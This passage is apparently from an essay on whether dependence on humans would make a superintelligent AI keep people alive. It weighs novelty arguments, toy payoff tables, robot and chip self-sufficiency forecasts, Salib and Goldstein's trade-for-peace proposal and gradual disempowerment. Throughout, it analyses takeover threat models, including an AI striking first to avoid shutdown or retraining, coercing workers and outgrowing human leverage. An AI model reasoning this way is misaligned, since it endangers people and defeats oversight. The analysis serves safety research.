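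An AI might also need people to judge what is interesting. Researchers have found this judgement hard to replace, as Minimo's cluttered theorems showed, but part of the difficulty is that they want results that people find interesting. The paperclip maker doesn't have that constraint, so it could judge a question by whether the answer helped it make paperclips.

Another of Musk's claims counts against his argument. When Patel asked how anyone could check the work of an AI that designs rocket engines beyond human understanding, Musk answered that "Reality is the best verifier". He expects future AIs to train on physical tests, since a badly designed rocket blows up regardless of what anyone believes. If so, an AI will get much of the outside information it needs from physical tests, which it can run without people.

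The evidence therefore weakens the second premise. It suggests that an AI needs contact with something outside itself, but not that this has to be human.

### People compared with other sources

An AI could get novelty from physical experiments, the rest of nature or other AIs. The preservation argument holds only if humans are worth the resources needed to preserve them even when these alternatives are available.

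Experiments have an advantage over watching human society because an AI can choose them. If it needs to know how a material behaves under pressure, it can test the material. Watching people shows it only what they happen to do, and only some of that will be relevant to its goals. On the other hand, there may be only a few basic laws of physics, and an AI might learn them all and have only applications left to explore.

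Living nature is a more difficult rival to humans, because the complexity argument applies to it just as well. Evolution produced novelty for billions of years before people existed. An AI that valued Earth for its complexity might protect the rainforests and regard people as a threat to that complexity, because they have driven many species to extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think other AIs would be a better source of novelty than humans. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website If Anyone Builds It, they grant for the sake of argument that diverse perspectives help even a superintelligence. But they say it could get more diversity by designing a wide range of AI minds, which would use less energy than people do.

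Today's AI populations are not a convincing substitute for people. Language models left to interact soon narrowed to a small range of ideas, and even the mixture of models that widened Donaghy and Rastogi's search had learned from human writing. But Yudkowsky and Soares are describing minds that a superintelligence would design. Experiments with today's models can't show how varied those minds would be, so the comparison between people and AI populations remains open.

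Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an AI to value people if its only goal was to find simple explanations for what it observed, because people produce science and art, which are rich in simple patterns. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a machine could produce such patterns far faster. Imagine a device that uses a 100-digit seed to compute a million random-looking digits, prints them and then reveals the seed. The AI sees a million unpredictable digits and then learns that 100 digits explain them all. It could build vast numbers of these devices and never speak to a person again. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument to Schmidhuber in public in 2009.

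The reply holds for an AI that values explanations for their own sake, but not for one that needs knowledge for some other purpose, because the digits contain no information about the world. The paperclip maker would learn nothing from them that helped it against a rival.

### A toy comparison

The following numbers are invented to show what the answer depends on. One unit of resources is 1% of the land, energy and materials that human civilisation uses in a year, and the units of information are arbitrary.

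| Source | Resources per year | Learnable information per year | Information per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of human civilisation | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| A small human population under study | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical experiments | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Varied AI populations | 100 | 300 | 3 |

An AI with 100 units to spend could use 1 on the small population and 99 on AI populations, and learn 30 + 297 = 327. It would therefore not choose the whole civilisation, which yields 50.

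People can be worth keeping even if they aren't the best source, though, because the other sources may yield less as the AI puts more into them. Suppose that, after the first 100 units, one more unit adds 300/x units of information if it goes to AI populations and 200/x if it goes to experiments, where x is the amount already put into that source. Keeping the whole civilisation instead of the small population takes 99 more units and adds 20 units of information, or about 0.2 per unit. The gain from AI populations falls to 0.2 when x reaches 1,500, and the gain from experiments when x reaches 1,000. Beyond both points, keeping everyone is the better use of the next 99 units.

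The strongest point in Musk's favour is that an AI with enough resources could preserve people even if it ranked them last. It could acquire a great many, because there is a billion times more sunlight in space than on Earth, as Schmidhuber noted in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017).

Two things can still reverse the result. First, the AI could turn the 99 units into paperclips instead of information. Keeping everyone yields 0.2 units of information per unit of resources, so the AI will do it only if it values one unit of information more than five units of resources, and it may value information less as it learns. Second, the AI could keep a second small population under different conditions. If that added 25 units of information for 1 unit of resources, it would yield far more information per unit of resources than keeping the rest of civilisation.

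### How much of humanity the need would require

The small population matters because a little of humanity may contain most of what there is to learn. Suppose an AI wants to estimate the average of some fixed human trait, and its uncertainty about the average is initially as large as the variation between people. Measuring n people gives it

½ × log₂(1 + n) bits

of information about that average. Eight billion people provide 16.4 bits and 8,000 people provide 6.5, so a millionth of the population supplies about 40% of the information. A further eight billion people would add only half a bit.

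An AI that needed humans for their novelty might not need to keep any of them alive. The If Anyone Builds It page *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that an AI interested in its own history could store a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, and perhaps run an occasional simulation. Alexander predicts on Astral Codex Ten that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. He predicts that it would then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

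Schmidhuber also expects AIs' interest in humans to fade, even though he was one of the first to propose that they would be curious about us. He told The Hindu that they will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they will care much more about other AIs. He doesn't expect them to exterminate people, but his reason is that they will move into space and have little to do with us, not that they will value us for our novelty.

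Defenders reply that human society keeps changing, so an AI could never finish learning about it, and a record of it would gain nothing new once the people were gone. Rare individuals strengthen this reply. If one person in 100 million produces the kind of insight that Chakrabarti describes, a population of eight billion contains about 80 of them, but a sample of 8,000 has only a 0.008% chance of containing even one. This supports keeping billions of people, as long as the AI can't produce such insights itself or find an easier way to get more of the people who do.

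They also reply that nobody can simulate such a society without a great deal of computation. *AI Needs Us?* illustrates this with billiards. To predict a ball's ninth collision, a physicist has to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. To predict the 56th, the physicist has to account for every particle in the universe. Human society presumably contains many events that depend on equally small causes.

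The billiard table is an odd example, however, because it is unpredictable but takes few resources to keep. If an AI needed only unpredictability, it could keep a few billiard tables instead of humans. Learning also doesn't require exact prediction. Weather forecasters can't say what the weather will be on a given day next year, but they know a great deal about storms. An AI could likewise learn from simulations that got every individual event wrong, provided they got the general patterns right.

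An AI that simulated people would need some way to check its simulations. In the comments on *AI Needs Us?*, one reader argued that it would need real people to calibrate them but could discard those people afterwards. The author doubted that calibration could ever be complete. If society keeps changing, the author has a point, because an old calibration will become inaccurate. But a modest population might be enough to keep the simulations calibrated. Another possibility raised in the comments is thousands of planets with real people and artificial skies, which would keep many humans alive but leave them with little future.

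*AI Needs Us?* adds that a sufficiently detailed simulated person might be conscious, in which case switching off the simulation would be killing. That would restrain an AI with moral concern for conscious beings, but such an AI would already have a reason not to kill the original humans, without the argument from novelty.

Option value has a similar weakness. It gives an AI a good reason to wait while it is uncertain, but a commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an AI, replied that its uncertainty would not last. Once it had settled on the best strategy, people would survive only if they were part of it. The letter also asks an AI that is determined to kill people to make sure first that it can bring them back, which would keep the option open with fewer resources than keeping them alive.

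It is therefore unsettled how much of humanity an AI would need. It could need everyone, if rare people matter and nothing else can replace them, or it could need only stored human data and no living people.

### Whether an AI would act on the need

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trying to preserve itself might find it rational to eliminate its dependence on humans and then make sure they could never shut it off. An AI that relied on people for novelty would have the same reason to develop other sources.

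*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* concedes part of this. It ranks self-preservation above preserving complexity and assumes that people pose no threat to the AI's survival. That assumption is weakest early on, when people can still switch the AI off or build a rival. The AI also has few resources to spare at that stage. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places the main remaining risk of extinction in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. An AI might therefore remove people before keeping them all becomes worthwhile.

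The essay cites human behaviour as evidence that intelligent beings come to value complexity. People protect some isolated islanders from contact and sterilise Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet. These are real examples of restraint, but the behaviour of one species, with its own evolved feelings about nature, is weak evidence about almost all possible superintelligences. The essay also proposes testing whether AI models show a preference for complexity as they become more capable. That would be more informative, but the essay reports no results.

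Musk wants to give the AI curiosity as a goal, so it would not have to work out that people are useful. Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce the same behaviour. An AI could explore jungles and icy moons because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that nothing was left to be uncertain about. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it was studying. Musk told Patel that the outcome is only a matter of probabilities, and that trying is better than not trying.

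Heylighen (2026) raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubting that language models have goals of their own. Living things must maintain themselves to survive, and evolution gave them drives to do so. Language models have no such drive, and their goals come from users' prompts. Heylighen also doubts that a superintelligence could pursue one fixed goal in the way the paperclip story requires. So many factors interact in the real world that no physical computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes, a difficulty known as the frame problem. An intelligent system has to know what is relevant, and language models learn this, along with human values, from human text.

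If Heylighen is right, there is little reason to expect a language model either to exterminate people or to preserve them for their novelty, because both predictions assume an AI that works out what it needs and pursues it. His argument may not cover every system, since developers now run language models as agents for long periods, and some of those agents have worked around restrictions to finish a task. It is debatable whether these agents have drives in Heylighen's sense, but they can pursue an objective that no user would endorse in detail.

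The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns the motives of systems that don't exist yet, and the closed-loop experiments provide no evidence about it.

### Being needed and being treated well

Even if the argument so far is right and an AI keeps people because it learns from them, it might treat them badly. Scientists keep fruit flies for the same reason, as Alexander points out, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

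Yudkowsky and Soares make the general case in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on If Anyone Builds It. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. Such an AI could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical rather than cherish people for being roughly symmetrical. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only humans satisfied, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. They say the same reasoning applies to truth, beauty or anything other than concern for people.

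Chickens show how this works. Nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, so people need chickens and keep them in enormous numbers. Farmers bred them to lay faster and housed them in whatever way produced the cheapest eggs. Some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that they can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the demand for eggs.

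Unlike a hen, which keeps laying in confinement, people might stop producing novelty if they were confined. A free society may well invent more than a captive one, and this is the defenders' best argument that an AI that found people useful would also leave them free. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* asked why an AI would not send people to "the creativity salt mines", or replace them with a more obedient engineered species. The essay's defence was that interference contaminates the data, as when a new language model trains on text that an older one generated.

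That defence protects people from interference, but it doesn't make their lives good. An AI that refused to interfere would also refuse to stop a plague or a war, and it might even learn more from a war than from a century of peace. Experimenters also usually want an untouched control group, so the worry about contamination could justify leaving one population alone while the AI interfered freely with the rest.

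An efficient solution to a problem can be one that nobody wanted. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and colleagues bred populations of beetles for slow growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. A more benign solution would have been to eat less. Breeding beetles is not the same as reasoning about people, so the experiment doesn't predict what an AI would do, but it does show that setting a goal leaves open how it will be met.

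Musk prefers to compare humans to chimpanzees. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected areas. Patel had already observed that people who try to understand the universe do not try to expand the chimpanzees' territory. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that the species now at risk of extinction are the ones that are costly to preserve. Chimpanzees in a reserve survive because somebody wants them to and because the land is not worth too much to anyone else, and they have no control over either condition.

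The final premise therefore fails whatever experiments eventually show about closed loops. Even if people were the only possible source of novelty, an AI could get what it needed from them while keeping them captive or miserable. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* had the same worry, fearing that persuading an AI to keep people for its own purposes would replace a risk of extinction with a risk of lasting suffering.

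Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little. Musk also relies on more than curiosity. He told Patel he would instruct Grok, xAI's model, to remember that humanity is its "daddy" and to expand human consciousness.

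## Whether dependence on humans limits AI or gives people leverage

Being hard to replace might make people safer even if no AI ever valued them as a source of novelty. An AI that learns from humans might never get far ahead of them, people might be able to stop a dangerous AI by refusing to work for it, or both sides might gain more from trade than from conflict.

### A ceiling on ability and a limit on speed

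Dependence on people could limit an AI's ability, which would keep it near the human level permanently, or it could limit only its speed, which would delay it, for example while it waits for people to run an experiment. Some people combine these two claims when they argue that AI that learns from people can't get far ahead of them, so there will be time to react.

As a general rule, the ceiling is false. AlphaStar began by imitating human players and ended up better than almost all of them. But the answer varies by domain:

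- In board games, neither limit holds, since self-play needs no human examples and passes human players within days.
- In mathematics, models that started from human text have settled questions nobody had answered. Proof checkers work quickly, so people limit the pace mainly through the supply of good questions.
- In machine learning research, the agents in Epoch AI's test fell well short of a human-designed training method. That is a gap in ability, but nothing in the test traces it to having learned from humans.
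- In medicine and materials science, a system with only old records can't deduce a measurement that nobody has made. Once it can order new experiments, the ceiling becomes a speed limit, which depends on how long patients take to recover or metals take to corrode.

The best evidence for a ceiling concerns tasks that only a judge can score, such as writing or advice. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, filtering improved a model only until it approached its verifier's level of knowledge. A system that learns from human ratings may likewise stop improving once the raters can no longer tell which outputs are better. But a better judge, human or not, would raise this ceiling.

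Even researchers who think current methods will reach a limit don't expect that limit to be permanent. According to The Decoder, Hughes and colleagues believe that more data and computing power alone won't produce superhuman AI, but that combining large models with open-ended methods is only a few steps away.

Reliance on human work limits how fast AI can speed up research, which gives people time, but this limit can disappear quickly. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and people have to do 10 days of the work. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the maximum speedup is tenfold. If the human part shrinks to one day, the maximum rises to a hundredfold. The last few human tasks therefore hold progress back the most, and automating them could cause a sudden acceleration after years of modest change.

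### What people could withhold

An AI that needs people to maintain it has a reason not to kill them all, and people could threaten to stop maintaining it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence, when an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If a plague killed everyone, such a population could still run its power plants, mine quartz, make chips and repair its robots.

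Forecasts of when AI might become self-sufficient differ widely. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Existing data gives people little leverage, because developers already have copies of it. New measurements give them more, but only where people have to take the measurements. An AI with its own sensors and laboratories could collect many of them itself. It would still need people for facts about people, such as how a patient responds to a drug.

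AI depends more strongly on humans for physical work. Lee argues that robots lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and that they wear out too fast. Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their "brains", which are improving quickly. Durability strongly affects how many robots can work at once. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, there would be about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen, assuming none wore out. If each lasted only a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

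Chip production also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also warns that a superintelligence might skip robots and design tiny self-replicating machines, in which case today's factories would be a poor guide to how long the dependence will last.

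AI's dependence on people for legal authority looks durable because under current law no AI, however capable, can own a data centre or enforce a contract. But an AI needs only one willing person or company to sign on its behalf. The law also protects people only as long as someone enforces it, so if AI systems came to run the police and the courts, this dependence would end without any change in the law.

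### Whether people could refuse together

Leverage also depends on how many people have to refuse. If 10 million people can do a job and the AI needs 9 million of them, a strike by slightly more than 1 million is enough to stop it. If the AI needs only 1,000, more than 9,999,000 have to refuse. A few workers, such as the engineers who know how to fix a particular chip-making machine, can still have great power if nobody else can do their job, but only until someone trains a replacement.

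Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. If it needed only a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could manage with workers it had coerced or who sided with it. These workers might not need expertise. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra and Lee still disagree about how small the workforce could get, because Lee expects many jobs to need a person on site, such as at a particular mine in Chile.

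People would also have to agree there was a danger, and then give up their wages while others kept working. Companies and countries that kept cooperating with the AI would gain an advantage over those that stopped. If hospitals and food supplies had come to depend on the machines, people could not switch them off without harming themselves.

People could avoid the problem of coordinating a refusal by preparing it in advance. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI far more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. It wouldn't have to work every time, because even the risk of losing chip production would make an attack less attractive. But it would be less of a deterrent to an AI that had stockpiled chips or could build its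 own factories.

### Why trade might keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, proposed the dead hand as an addition to a larger plan for peace through trade. They consider an AI that has goals its owners don't share and is powerful enough that either side might win a conflict. Its owners want to shut it down or retrain it, because it spends valuable computing time on the wrong goals. The AI expects this and has a reason to strike first. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI:

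| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. People get 1,000 instead of 0 by attacking if the AI attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't, so they do better by attacking either way. The same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They are based on the assumptions that attacking first is an advantage and that a war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

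A treaty wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce that one sale. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

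There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both groups could expect to continue to have something to offer each other.

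Trade also doesn't make attack irrational, because each side still wants to attack if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. If V is the total value of future trade to one side, that side does better by trading only if it believes the other will trade with a probability above

1,000 / (V − 4,000)

This follows from the payoffs above, with V in place of the 3,000 for leaving each other alone:

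| Value of future trade (V) | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 5,000 or less | No level is enough |

As human contributions lose value, the AI needs more confidence in people for peace to last. Peace can fail while human work is still worth something, because the AI must gain more from trade than from an attack. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal, such as mining ore or generating energy. By then an AI would have had a reason to attack for some time, unless it cared about people or feared the losses an attack would bring.

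### Two weaknesses in the model

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed for trade to match an attack. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of exchanges that starts at 3 adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. If the gain from each exchange falls from 3 to 0.3, that limit falls to 0.006%.

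Their model also gives an attacker the same total however long it has been trading, as if the attack wiped out its earlier profits. Their appendix shows why this matters with a three-round example in which each round of cooperation earns 4 and a surprise attack earns 10. After cooperating twice, two players have 8 each. In the model, a third round of cooperation brings each player's total to 12, while an attack leaves the attacker with 10. If the attacker could keep its 8, it would end up with 18, so it would attack.

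This problem is less serious if trade has no foreseeable end, because there are always more profits to lose. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on this condition. But if both sides expect human labour to lose its value by a certain date, only the trade remaining before then counts. If 1,000 exchanges remain, each worth 3, the remaining trade is worth 3,000, and past profits give the AI no reason to wait.

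### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep its value even if AIs became better at everything. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing time to search for primes.

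Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task. Whether an AI would gain from trading with people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it can save them by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for energy, and Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would be to "let humans starve in the dark".

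Gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage. An AI won't pay a person more than it would cost the AI to do the job itself. Suppose it can do an hour of human work with 10 cents' worth of computing. It might pay someone 8 cents, and both would gain. But if a day's food costs $2, that person would need 25 hours of work to buy it. The wage would rise if chips were scarce and fall again as they got cheaper.

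Comparative advantage doesn't protect property either, because the stronger side may prefer theft even when trade would produce a gain. Salib and Goldstein mention that inquisitors in Portugal targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort their money, even though the persecution damaged the country's trade. Their plan therefore includes rights to own property and to sue, but those rights need an enforcer that the AI can't overpower.

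A peaceful bargain can also leave the weaker side with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from war and will reject any peace that offers less. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, people can expect only 4% from war, so they might have to accept a peace that gives them little more.

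The plan could also strengthen an AI until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein think the rights make no difference for AIs that people can easily control or for those that could defeat humanity at almost no cost. For AIs in between, they expect the rights to reduce the risk overall, but an AI might use its earnings to become too powerful to restrain. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. Courts could fine an AI that owns property because it would have something to lose. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether people can detect violations by systems as capable as they are.

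### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people a form of leverage, though they seldom use it deliberately. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments educate citizens because they need skilled workers and willing armies. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order.

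If AI does this work instead, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI plans to seize power. Companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would automate their armies to keep up with rivals. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and boycotts would lose theirs because people would have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

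Redistribution could keep people fed but wouldn't restore their leverage. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could also outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even in a rich economy.

The oil comparison supports the general idea, but it isn't a forecast. Some institutions might go on serving people out of habit, law or conviction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a political backlash could interrupt it and prolong the need for human workers. Still, Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions would lose one of their main reasons to treat people well.

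### Keeping people in the loop by design

People could also deliberately keep a role for themselves. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) calls for developers to build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. Humans and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and analyse errors together. Developers would create benchmarks for this collaboration and train models to do well on them, as they already do for programming.

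Weston and Foerster, who were at Meta when they wrote the paper, claim that having people and AI work together to improve AI would be faster and safer than letting AI improve itself alone. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people could redirect the work at every step. They contrast this with Silver and Sutton's era of experience, which Silver and Sutton themselves say "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene".

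Keeping people involved plausibly makes the research safer, as long as they understand the work well enough to notice problems. The claim that it also makes the research faster will probably stop being true. Weston and Foerster present no experiment comparing the two approaches, and they expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". Once human review takes more time than it saves by preventing errors, removing people will speed up the research. A company that kept them would then be choosing safety over speed, and might fall behind one that didn't.

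Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, warns that competitive pressure while AI is improving itself "could be irresistible". AI companies plan to use AI labour for safety research at that point, but none has committed a specific share of it. Keeping humans involved will therefore require rules that bind all competing companies, because humans' usefulness won't protect their role for long.

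### Dependence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might want to argue in one that because an AI needs people, it won't act against them. Such a claim should name the task the AI needs people to do, because an AI that can't repair its own cooling system may still be able to write all its own software. It should also state how many people can do the task, how many would have to refuse, and whether the AI could manage with a few whom it had bribed or threatened.

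Developers can test some of these claims by removing the human input and measuring what happens. Liu and colleagues did this by taking away the documents their environment designer read. Nobody can run that experiment on the world economy, so Cotra proposes mapping every step that sustains AI, from mines and power plants to chip factories, and tracking how many people each step needs. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

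Wages would be a misleading measure. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. The remaining human workers could therefore be highly paid in the last years before they are no longer needed.

A claim that AI depends on humans should also state how long it is expected to hold. Informed forecasts of AI self-sufficiency range from less than ten years to never, so a developer should plan for the early end of the range and repeat the measurements whenever AI takes over another step. The other safeguards should work even if AI no longer needs people, because that need may be its only reason to leave them alone.
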